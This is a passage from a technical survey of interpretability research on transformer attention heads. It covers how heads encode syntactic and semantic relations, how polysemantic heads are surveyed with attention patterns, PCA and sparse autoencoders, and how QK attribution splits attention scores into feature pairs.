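Limisiewicz and colleagues made the most detailed study of sharing. They compared attention in an English BERT and a multilingual BERT with parses in Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme designed to work across languages. For every relation, at least one head in the English model beat the baseline in at least one direction. They also averaged the attention of up to four heads per relation. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent.

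| Relation | Direction | Baseline | Best head | Up to four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | to governor | 56.5 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Auxiliary | to governor | 69.2 | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Adjectival modifier | to governor | 78.3 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Object | to governor | 39.2 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Subject | from governor | 45.8 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| Noun modifier | from governor | 25.4 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Adverbial clause | to governor | 9.3 | 26.3 | 40.7 |

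Averaging helps because one relation can be split between heads. For adjectives, one head found the noun when it was at most two positions away, and another found it when it was further off. With twelve relations, two directions and four heads for each, the selection could have used 96 different heads. It used only 48 because many heads served several relations, as Limisiewicz and colleagues explain.

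To see which relations shared heads, they chose a set of heads for each relation in each of nine languages and counted the heads that any two sets had in common. In every language except Japanese, the sets for adjectival modifiers, auxiliaries and determiners overlapped. Objects and noun modifiers shared at least one head in all nine languages. The heads for subjects were similar across most of the languages, but they rarely served any other relation.

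The heads that Limisiewicz and colleagues call multipurpose may each encode only one relation. By their own explanation, these heads tend to find the root of a phrase, the word on which the rest of the phrase depends. In "the old dog", both "the" and "old" depend on "dog", and in "has been barking", both "has" and "been" depend on "barking". A head that always attends to the main word of the phrase would therefore have high accuracy on determiners, adjectives and auxiliaries, which UD labels as three separate relations.

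The evidence for a single rule is suggestive at best. The researchers noticed that the shared heads don't concentrate on any one part of speech, which is what a general rule would predict. But a head with one rule for nouns and another for verbs would also attend to both.

Word order is another possible explanation, because English determiners, adjectives and auxiliaries all come before their governors. A rule like "attend to the next noun or main verb" would do well on all three. French is a useful check, since most French adjectives follow the noun. The French set for adjectives still shared two heads with the German set and one with those of the other languages. The researchers point out that this overlap might come from the few common adjectives that precede the noun, such as "petit" and "grand". They also show a head that finds the nouns of French adjectives and partly does so in German,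 English and Czech, where the adjective comes first, so its rule probably doesn't depend on one word order.

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) found a BERT head with many more roles. They divided the average attention weight on the target words by the average weight on all tokens, and assigned a role to a head if the mean of this ratio over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3. They tested for significance because a few extreme inputs could inflate a head's average. One head in a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering had eight of the nine roles they tested, which included attention to nearby words and to separators as well as four dependency relations.

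This criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. In an input of 60 tokens, the average attention weight is 1/60, so a single target word needs only 5% of the attention to reach a ratio of 3. A head can therefore meet the criterion for many relations while giving most of its attention to other tokens. Dependency accuracy is too strict, because it counts only the strongest link.

### Semantic relations

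*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests the same heads for grammatical and semantic relations in InternLM2-1.8B, a text-generating model with 384 heads. The relations are three grammatical dependencies (subject, object and modifier) and seven relations from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about pairs of entities. The seven include "part of", "used for" and "hyponym of" ("is a kind of").

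Ren and colleagues test the head's output. Suppose a text mentions a pen and says that it is used for writing. An ordinary induction head that attends to "pen" would make "pen" more likely as the next word. Ren and colleagues looked for heads that attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely. They call these semantic induction heads and measure them as follows.

1. Take a token that comes after both words of the pair, and keep the case only if the head attends most to the first word of the pair, with more than 2.2 times the weight of any other token.
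2. Project the output of the head's OV circuit onto the vocabulary, to see which words the head makes more likely.
3. Among the words already in the text, find those with an above-average probability, and calculate the second word's share of the total excess. The average of this share is the relation index.

The highest indices for the subject and object relations were close to 0.3. When the researchers replaced the second word with an arbitrary one, every head's index stayed below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the subject relation was spread over more heads. Each semantic relation had between 5 and 15 prominent heads.

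Relations of the same family shared heads. Head 4 of layer 2 was often the strongest for dependency relations, and some heads recurred across different semantic relations. But Ren and colleagues analyse the two families separately and name no head that scores high on both. They conclude that the mapping between human-defined relations and heads is many-to-many.

An overlap between the syntactic and semantic families would be hard to interpret because the two were tested on different input. For the semantic relations, the researchers replaced every entity with a capital letter and deleted the most frequent function words. Since a letter carries none of the entity's meaning, the head had to get the relation from the surrounding words and could not have used any similarity between the two entities. The attending token is a third token, so the index measures what a head writes after attending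 to a word. It doesn't show that the QK circuit gives a high score to the two words of the relation.

Researchers can also test the OV circuit without running the model. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) multiply a head's OV weights by the model's input and output embeddings to score every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. They then count how often, in a list of known pairs such as countries and capitals, the second word is among the top-scoring tokens for the first. They classify a head as having the relation if this holds for at least 15% of the pairs.

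They tested 20 relations in six models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 70B. Heads often encoded several relations, and a single head tended to encode more of them in smaller models. Disabling the heads for "country to capital" reduced accuracy on such questions from 97% to zero, while disabling random heads left it at 95%. The 20 relations include synonyms and grammatical forms such as past tenses, but no links between words in a sentence, so the tests can't identify a head that combines a dependency relation with similarity in meaning.

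In the BERT studies, the relation closest to similarity is coreference, which links two mentions of the same thing. Clark and colleagues found that head 5-4 picked the correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word. The gap was larger for ordinary noun phrases (58% against 40%), and they suggest that the head can match synonyms. It was not the best head for any of the dependency relations they listed.

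Other researchers have reported semantic heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, mentions heads for the roles in a described situation, dictionary-type relations and commonsense relations. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) found information about who acts and who is acted upon in many BERT heads.

None of these studies reports a head that encodes both a dependency relation and similarity in meaning. This is only weak evidence that such heads are rare, because none of the studies scored every head for both relations on the same sentences.

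### Tests on current text generators

Most models today are decoders, or text generators. Their mask complicates the test because only the later word in a pair can attend to the other. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) therefore guess that a word's governor is the word with the strongest attention link to or from it.

Attention weights for the two kinds of link differ in scale. The tenth token in a text divides its attention among ten tokens, an average of 0.1 each. In a context of 1,024 tokens, later tokens divide theirs among about 500 on average, or 0.002 each. This could bias the test towards earlier words, but Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results when they corrected for it. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses a similar test for links involving function words, such as articles and prepositions.

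Aoyama and Wilcox applied this test to Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, and to small GPT-2 models they trained themselves. Attention along dependency links appeared abruptly. In Pythia this happened after about 512 million tokens, and scores on a grammar benchmark rose soon afterwards. When they penalised such attention while training a GPT-2 model, its grammar scores were lower. But their overall measure averages the best head for each relation, so it doesn't show whether one head was best for several relations.

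Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, looked directly for heads that encode several relations. They tested four recent decoders (two EuroLLM models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B), mainly on translation that depends on context. For example, the correct German translation of "it" depends on the gender of the German noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence.

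The researchers forced a head to put 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as that noun, and checked whether the model preferred the correct translation more often. Testing every head on every relation would have taken too much computation, so they used gradients to pick the most promising combinations, about 3% of the total. Some heads, which they call "general-purpose" heads, helped with several relations, in different languages and for different kinds of ambiguity. In EuroLLM 1.7B, with one sentence of context, forcing head 18-6 to attend from the translated pronoun to the noun in the translated context raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points from a baseline of 83.1%.

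These heads are weaker evidence that one head encodes several relations than their name suggests, because the intervention sets the attention by hand and bypasses the QK circuit. It shows that what the head copies is useful when the head is made to attend to various words, but not that the head would attend to them by itself. Maka and colleagues similarly conclude that the outputs of such a head probably share some component.

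They also found heads that attend strongly to a relation without any measurable benefit. In EuroLLM 1.7B, head 14-9 attended from the translated word to the corresponding word in the source, but setting this attention to values between 1% and 99% made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers suspect that other heads perform the same function. A high dependency accuracy also shows only where a head attends, so ablation or a similar experiment is needed to test whether the model relies on that attention.

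*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaced the activation of individual heads in three multilingual models with the activation from another sentence. In Llama 3 and in Aya Expanse, replacing a single head's activation pushed the next word strongly towards the other sentence's syntax and weakly towards its language. In mGPT, the effect was spread over more heads. One head can therefore influence two properties of the output, but the output language is not a relation between two tokens.

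### How the test can mislead

Position is the most common confound. Pande and colleagues found that on average 70.9% of the syntactic heads in BERT were also local heads, which favour tokens at most two positions away. A head's scores for syntax and for closeness had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the task. Heads for subjects often also attended to the next word, and heads for objects often also attended to the previous one.

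The positional baseline only partly controls for this. It rules out a head that attends at a fixed distance, but not one that follows a looser rule such as "attend to the nearest verb on the left". That rule gets all five sentences in the worked example right without any information about which words are objects. Longer sentences with a second verb between the object and its own verb would show whether the head follows this rule.

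A parse also follows conventions that were not part of the model's training data. In a phrase like "the dog's tail", the standard annotation links "dog" to "tail", while head 7-6 in BERT attends from "'s" to "tail". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct, which gave the head an accuracy of 80.5% on possessives.

Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation to suit BERT. In "a cat is an animal", Universal Dependencies makes "animal" the root of the sentence, but BERT's attention fits better with "is" as the root. After this and two similar changes, the accuracy of the combined subject heads rose from 70.1% to 76.0%. But the new annotation also makes subjects easier to find by position alone, and the baseline rose from 24.6% to 45.8%. The heads' advantage over the baseline therefore shrank from about 45 points to 30.

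Testing a head for named relations misses any relation that isn't on the list. The year-and-newline head in Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably fail every dependency test, and a researcher might conclude that it has no particular function. To find such behaviours, researchers have to survey what the head attends to in ordinary text, without a fixed list.

The hardest confound in separating syntax from meaning is that grammatically linked words, such as "drink" and "water" or "read" and "letters", are often related in meaning too. A head that links associated words would attend from "water" to "drink" and be counted as correct for the object relation, even if it had no information about grammar. The positional baseline can't detect this because it ignores the words.

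Some indirect evidence suggests that vocabulary matters. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tested how well a probe, a small model trained on a language model's activations, recovers different dependency relations. The probe did worse on relations whose governors are more diverse, and the paper conjectures that attention heads have the same difficulty. If so, part of a head's high accuracy on a relation may come from a limited set of familiar words. To measure how much, a researcher needs sentences that vary grammar and meaning independently, for example by giving "drink" an unlikely object and placing "water" elsewhere in the sentence.

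## Surveying what a head does on ordinary text

Testing a head on a single task can miss its other functions, as can testing it for named relations. Researchers often choose a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, find the heads that matter most for it, and name those heads after the task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that this practice sorts heads into crude, separate classes and that such names are of limited use for polysemantic heads.

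A head's name can also be misleading. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions, and found no such questions among the examples on which it was most active. This didn't surprise them, because multiple-choice questions make up a small part of the training text and a whole head is unlikely to be used only for them.

So a researcher should examine a head on a broad sample of text that resembles the training data, though such a sample can hide a role the head rarely plays. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares what heads do on generic text with a prediction made from averages. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the heads that carry information about the current task were among the most predictable, so a survey of generic text would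 give little reason to examine them further.

Sample size matters for the same reason. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a sample of 5 million tokens contains about 50 cases, but someone who reads a few dozen random examples will probably see none. Researchers usually use a large sample to find candidate roles, then write prompts to test each one.

Researchers can now take a first look at a head without running a model. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models, with data computed on the Pile, a large public text collection. Users can rank a model's heads by measures such as the induction score, which is a head's average attention in cases of induction, and then read examples for each head.

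### Sorting attention patterns

The simplest survey uses only the attention pattern. In 2023, researchers did this for head 1.4 of a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier work on how this model completes Python docstrings had found that the head attends to recent tokens in one part of a prompt and does induction in another. To see what else it did, the researchers took these steps.

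1. They drew 5,000 prompts at random from the model's training data, which consists of web text and code.
2. They recorded the head's attention weights for every attending token. This gave about 5 million rows of weights.
3. They wrote rules for a few simple behaviours, such as attending to the last few tokens.
4. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the attention, and left all other rows unclassified.

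The 95% threshold is strict. In the first worked example, "chased" gave 67% of its attention to its object and 24% to a word of similar meaning. Neither relation reaches 95%, and together they account for only 91%, so this row would stay unclassified even with a rule for the mixture. (The researchers did have one mixed class, for recent tokens combined with induction.)

Attention to a few previous tokens was the most common behaviour. The next most common were "inactive" rows, in which the head attended to the special tokens at the start or end of a text, and unclassified rows. Unclassified rows made up less than half of the total, but their share was about 87% where the attending token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces.

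The researchers believe that most of these rows follow a relation they had noticed but not written a rule for, in which the head attends from an indented line break to another with deeper indentation. They also saw the head attend from the word "width" to recent arithmetic operators. They don't know how many rows such behaviours would explain.

They then tested whether the model relies on three of the behaviours. For each, they built prompts in which the head shows the behaviour at a known position and the correct next token is obvious. At that position, they replaced the head's attention pattern with one that attends only to the token marking the start of the text.

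| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct predictions, intact | Correct predictions, replaced | Mean probability of correct token, intact | Mean probability of correct token, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Indentation matching | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attention to previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

In the prompts involving attention to previous tokens, the probability of the correct token fell by 0.47, the largest drop of the three. The model usually still ranked that token first, so this kind of attention seems to matter least if we count only correct predictions.

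The researchers also replaced the pattern at each of the other positions in turn, which had little effect. Targeting one position at a time is a useful refinement of ablation for polysemantic heads, because it removes only what the head was doing at that position.

The results show that the model relies on head 1.4 for each behaviour in prompts made to elicit it, but not how much each behaviour contributes on ordinary text or how the head produces it. The researchers say they made no meaningful progress on the mechanism, so induction and indentation matching could share some query and key directions.

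Attention patterns are harder to read in later layers, because a token's position can hold information that earlier layers have moved there. In one middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues saw "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attend to an unrelated "a". The two words alone can't explain this attention, because the passage was about a trip to Zambia and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

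Writing rules by hand for every head is also slow. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) automated the sorting in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* by treating each attention pattern as an image. They trained an image network to fill in patterns with half the area hidden, then used it to turn each pattern into a list of 512 numbers. They clustered these lists separately for each head. They did this for every head in three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, with about 110,000 patterns per head.

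In the 3-billion-parameter version, most heads had only a few clusters. The 7-billion version had far more variety, especially in later layers. The 15-billion version had fewer highly varied heads than the 7-billion one, though some still produced a wide range of patterns.

A cluster in this survey is a visual shape, which may not correspond to a relation. A head that attends to the next word from both determiners and adjectives would produce the same diagonal line for both. Conversely, the network put similar square patterns of different sizes into different clusters. One in eleven inputs was a string of random tokens, which could give a head an extra cluster that never occurs in real code. All the other inputs were Java files cut to 256 tokens, so the survey can't detect relations between tokens farther apart than that.

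### Clustering queries, keys and outputs

Two behaviours that look different in the text may be the same inside the head, because different tokens can produce nearly identical queries or keys. The head's vectors give some evidence of whether they are the same. Luger and colleagues used these vectors to study what they call a line-width head, the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles years, split words and line breaks.

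The plots that separated its three behaviours were made with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for showing vectors with dozens of dimensions in the two or three directions along which they vary most. The check has four steps.

1. Find the pairs of tokens for which the head's output is largest. The output for a pair is what the OV circuit makes of the attended token, multiplied by the attention weight.
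2. Record the query, the key and the output for each pair.
3. Run PCA on the queries, the keys and the outputs separately, and plot the first few components.
4. Colour each point by a rule that uses only the tokens. For years, the attended token must be "1" and the attending token must be a three-digit number directly after it.

The colours matched the clusters. The procedure did not guarantee this, because the colours came from the tokens and the positions of the points came from the head's activations. When the researchers read more examples, the three behaviours accounted for most of them. This account is much more complete than the one of head 1.4, but the researchers chose this head partly because its behaviours separated so cleanly.

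Even so, the description of the year behaviour was wrong in one respect. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two pieces, and both the attention patterns and the features behind the scores suggested that the head links the pieces in all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off. Reading examples is a poor way to find such a boundary, since an example containing 1985 doesn't show that 1987 behaves differently.

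Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them, because clusters in a plot may have no effect on attention. Suppose a head's queries form two groups, at (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and its keys are (0, 1) and (0, 0). PCA separates the queries along the first coordinate. But both keys have a 0 there, so both groups of queries score 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, and the head attends in the same way. A plot can also miss a difference between two behaviours if they differ only in low-variance directions that the plot leaves out.

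The choice of token pairs is another limit. Pairs with the largest outputs are the clearest cases, but a role that the head carries out with small outputs won't appear in the plots. Luger and colleagues suggest testing polysemanticity more directly by splitting the head into several heads with one behaviour each and checking that together they reproduce the original.

### Sorting outputs with sparse autoencoders

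PCA gives a few directions for each head, which is too few for a head with dozens of roles. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder for each of the 12 attention layers in GPT-2 Small and used them to survey all 144 heads.

They applied the SAE just before the matrix $W_O$. At that point, each head has produced a weighted sum of vectors from the attended tokens, $z_k = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $k$ is the number of the head and $A$ and $W_V$ belong to that head. In GPT-2 Small, $z_k$ has 64 numbers. Joining the vectors of all 12 heads in a layer gives one vector of 768 numbers, $z_{cat}$, which the SAE rewrites approximately as

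$$z_{cat} \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_f$ is the unit-length direction of feature $f$, and $a_f \ge 0$ is how strongly the feature is active. In these SAEs, usually 20 or fewer features are active at a time. The directions $d_f$ make up the SAE's decoder.

Every direction consists of 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes, so Kissane and colleagues define the share of head $k$ in feature $f$ as

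$$h_{f,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{f,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{f,j} \rVert} .$$

For example, if a feature's slice has length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and 0 for the other ten, their shares are 0.8/1.4 = 57%, 0.6/1.4 = 43% and 0%. A feature that all 12 heads write equally would give each a share of 8%. Training the SAE on the joined vector rather than on each head alone allows it to find features that several heads write together.

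For each head, the researchers took the ten features in which it had the largest share. One researcher looked at the texts on which each feature was most active and judged whether the ten features had a common theme.

| Judgement on the top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related (plausibly monosemantic) | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
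| Two clear groups (plausibly two roles) | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else (polysemantic) | 118 | 81.9% |

The monosemantic candidates included head 6.9, whose ten features all concerned induction, and head 8.1, which copies prepositions such as "with" and "from" that appeared earlier. Features in the first four layers mostly responded to single words or word pairs. Later features became more abstract up to layer 9, where one head's features concerned things like what happens to time or to someone's eyes. In the last layer, the features mostly concerned grammar again.

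The method recovered several types of head that other researchers had already found, including previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads. The person judging the features mostly didn't know in advance which heads those were, so the matches are good evidence that the top features reflect something real about a head.

Kissane and colleagues also checked one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using SAEs. Its features had suggested that it performs two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. They made artificial prompts for each task and disabled the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both tasks, disabling head 10.2 increased the model's error the most.

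That experiment confirms that the head contributes to two quite different tasks, but it covers only one of the 130 heads that did not meet the strictest criterion. When the researchers looked for the suspected roles of other heads in ordinary web text, the results were messier. They attribute this partly to initial descriptions that were too broad, such as "succession" for a head that only handled succession between whole numbers.

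The survey also helped explain why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem redundant. The features of head 5.1 suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens before it does induction, while head 5.5 needs only one. The researchers tested this on real text by changing one token so that only one match remained. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

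### How much weight the 90% figure can bear

The widely quoted claim that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic comes from this survey. That figure counts every head as polysemantic except the 14 whose ten features were all closely related. It falls to 85% if the eight heads with one or two exceptions also count as monosemantic.

Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They reason that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, while ten related features are only weak evidence that it has just one. A head's rarer roles might appear further down the list, among features they did not examine.

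This is right if an unrelated feature always reflects a real role of the head, but some SAE features don't seem to reflect anything clear. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret 60% to 97%, with an average of 80%. Suppose each of a head's ten features independently has an 80% chance of being interpretable. Then even if every head were monosemantic, only about 11% of heads would have ten interpretable features. That is close to the 9.7% that passed the strictest test.

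The same calculation shows that uninterpretable features can't explain the whole result. If every head were monosemantic, about 68% would have at most two uninterpretable features and would still pass the looser test, which allows one or two exceptions. Only 15% of heads actually passed. Most heads in GPT-2 Small therefore seem to have more than one role, unless the uninterpretable features are concentrated in particular heads.

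Deciding which features are related is harder. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general context of a passage and make words from that context more likely. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers concede that it could equally be a monosemantic "context" head. They set a strict standard for relatedness, and one person applied it to all 144 heads. A second annotator with a looser standard could have reached a quite different percentage from the same features.

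The ranking of features is imperfect too. A head's share in a feature measures how much of the feature's direction belongs to that head, not how often the feature is active, so the top ten features could be rare ones. The researchers preferred a different measure, how much of the variation in a feature's activity comes from each head, but it takes more computation. In their spot checks, the two measures mostly gave similar rankings, although they differed more for a few heads, such as 8.5.

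Output features are also not the same as relations. One relation can produce many features. In a two-layer model, the team found hundreds of features for induction, each for a different predicted token. Two relations that lead to the same token can also produce the same feature. Kissane and colleagues note that their analysis leaves the QK circuit largely unexplained. The survey therefore supports the claim that most heads write several kinds of information, which is weaker than the claim that they encode several relations.

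### Weighing the roles of a successor head

A list of a head's roles doesn't show which ones matter most to the model's predictions. In an earlier study, *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured this for one head by adding up how much each role improved the predictions. They were looking for heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They fed number words, days, months and letters through each head's OV weights, and called a head a successor head if it favoured the correct next item for more than half of them. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

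The strongest one in Pythia-1.4B was head 12.0. To find out what it does on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues drew 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile. At every position, they replaced the head's output with its average and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. They changed only the head's direct contribution to the final prediction, not its effect on later layers. (An ablation can understate a head's role if other components make up for the loss.)

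They then sorted the positions where the head had helped, using four rules.

- **Succession:** the correct token is the successor of one of the five tokens with the most attention.
- **Acronyms:** the correct token is an acronym, and its last letter is the first letter of the most attended token. For "OSD", this could be "Defense".
- **Copying:** the correct token has already appeared and is one of the five most attended tokens.
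- **Greater-than:** the correct token comes later in a sequence than one of the five, but not directly after it, as with "first" and "third".

Succession, the behaviour the head is named after, accounted for the largest share of its total benefit on ordinary text, but only 38.2%. The other three behaviours together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the rules.

The four categories may not be separate roles. Gould and colleagues found that the head's OV weights generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so the greater-than behaviour could be a side effect of how the head does succession. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, and the researchers considered the combination of succession and acronyms the cleanest example of a polysemantic component in a language model at the time.

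They also point out that both roles can apply to the same text. After a phrase like "the First Limited Corporation", the model might have to predict "Second" or "FLC". A head with both roles can't use the general context to separate them, whereas a head that links the halves of years in one passage and line breaks in another can.

The rules are fairly loose. For instance, common words will often meet the copying rule by chance, because they recur so frequently and the rule accepts any of five attended tokens. So the percentages are better read as a rough ranking than as exact shares.

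### Whether larger models have more polysemantic heads

GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, so results from it may not carry over to larger models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* argues that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale because larger models pack more functions into each head, but the main survey across model sizes suggests the opposite.

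Elhelo and Geva sorted the 20 relations in their test of OV weights into four categories: knowledge, language, translation, and simple operations such as copying. They then measured what share of the heads with at least one relation had relations from more than one category. The share was 38% in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both sizes of Pythia, and 11% in both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Llama 3.1 8B is well below Pythia models of similar size, and they suspect this is because groups of its heads share keys and values.

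This trend doesn't show that heads in large models have fewer roles overall. The list of 20 relations stayed the same while the number of heads rose from 1,200 in GPT-2 XL to 5,120 in Llama 3.1 70B, so fewer heads would have to combine relations on the list. A larger model presumably also has many abilities that aren't on the list, and its heads could combine those.

Elhelo and Geva also surveyed heads without a fixed list. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they found the 30 vocabulary tokens the OV weights amplify most, listed the five tokens the head promotes most for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads, such as completing split words or moving from a day to a month and from a month to a year. In a comparison with human judges, it was right in 80% of cases about whether a pattern existed.

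This approach needs no text, so a small sample can't cause it to miss a role. But it only covers roles that show up as links between single vocabulary tokens, which excludes anything based on position. It also worked less well in the early layers, where GPT-4o found a pattern in only 20% to 60% of heads. The approach would probably miss what the line-width head does at line breaks.

The StarCoder2 survey doesn't settle the question either, since the variety of patterns rose from 3 to 7 billion parameters and then fell at 15 billion. These surveys also count different things (output features, known word pairs and visual shapes), so a percentage from one can't serve as a baseline for another. A trend with model size would be convincing only if it came from running the same broad survey at every size.

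## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Surveys of ordinary text show what a head attends to and what it writes, but they don't explain why a particular pair of tokens gets a high score. QK attribution explains the score for one pair of tokens at a time. It describes both tokens by their features and calculates how much each pair of features, one from each token, adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues set out the method for Claude 3.5 Haiku, as part of a system for tracing how the model arrives at an answer. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used the same kind of breakdown on GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

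### Multiplying out the score

An SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites the vector at the attending token as

$$x_i = b + \sum_f a_f(i)\, d_f + \varepsilon_i .$$

The symbols $a_f$, $d_f$ and $b$ mean the same as in the SAE formula for head outputs, with $b$ now called the bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The vector at the attended token, $x_j$, has the same form. Putting both into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

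$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \sum_f a_f(i)\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \sum_g a_g(j)\; b^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; b^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; E_{ij}.$$

The first sum has one term for every pair of a query feature (at the attending token) and a key feature (at the attended token). The next three parts involve the bias. The last part collects every product that contains an error:

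$$E_{ij} = \varepsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j .$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. The researcher then ranks the terms by size and reads the feature descriptions for the largest ones.

The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt ends with a second "Mary", which attends to "Sue". The table illustrates the terms with invented numbers, but the two large entries follow the interactions that Kamath and colleagues found.

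| At "Mary" (query) | Token after "Mary" | Name of aunt or uncle | Bias | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Error | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **7.6** |

The columns are the components of the key at "Sue". The two matching pairs of features account for 5.0 of the 7.6. The entry of 0.8 comes from the query's bias, so it raises the score of any aunt's or uncle's name, no matter which token attends to it.

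The key's bias column doesn't depend on the attended token, so it has no effect on the attention, however large its entries are. It makes sense to drop it before ranking.

The row and column totals are useful when a feature has many small interactions and no large one. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a public tool for Qwen3-1.7B, lists both the features with the largest totals and the strongest pairs, but for learned units that stand in for the model's heads.

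In two heads that Ge and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Small, different kinds of term contribute most to the attention score. On a text that repeats "WebM", head 5.1 attends from the second "Web" to the earlier "M", mostly because a "Web" feature interacts with a "preceded by Web" feature. Head 1.1 attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias, which is a fixed preference for certain tokens rather than a relation.

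The method can also find relations that researchers might not think to list. Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest pair combined a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was apparently matching rhymes.

### Why weak cross terms matter

We can tell that the head in the table has more than one term from just the four entries that pair the two named features on one side with the two on the other. The matching pairs contribute 3.0 and 2.0, and the cross terms contribute 0.2 and 0.1.

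If the head's score had only one term, the head would reduce each query feature to a single number, $\alpha_f$, and each key feature to a single number, $\beta_g$, and every entry would be $\alpha_f \beta_g$. The product of the two matching entries would then equal the product of the two cross terms, since both would be $\alpha_1\beta_1\alpha_2\beta_2$. In the table these products are 6.0 and 0.02, so the head needs at least two terms. This is what Kamath and colleagues mean when they say that the rank is at least 2.

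If the cross terms were 2.4 and 2.5 instead, both products would be 6.0 and one term would be enough. The head would respond to a mixture of the two query features and a mixture of the two key features. It would then attend strongly from a "Mary" who is nobody's aunt to the names of other people's aunts.

Cross terms of 1.5 would be an intermediate case. Their product is 2.25, so the head still needs two terms, but each relation partly triggers the other. In the toy heads of Lee and colleagues, such interactions appeared when two properties needed more dimensions than the head had. Strong cross terms can therefore reflect either a single relation or QK superposition, and comparing the products helps to tell which. They can also be an artefact of the SAE if the directions of its two features overlap.

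How strongly the features are active in a particular sentence doesn't affect this test. Each $a_f$ or $a_g$ multiplies a whole row or column, which changes both products by the same factor, so the rank of the four entries depends only on the weights and the feature directions.

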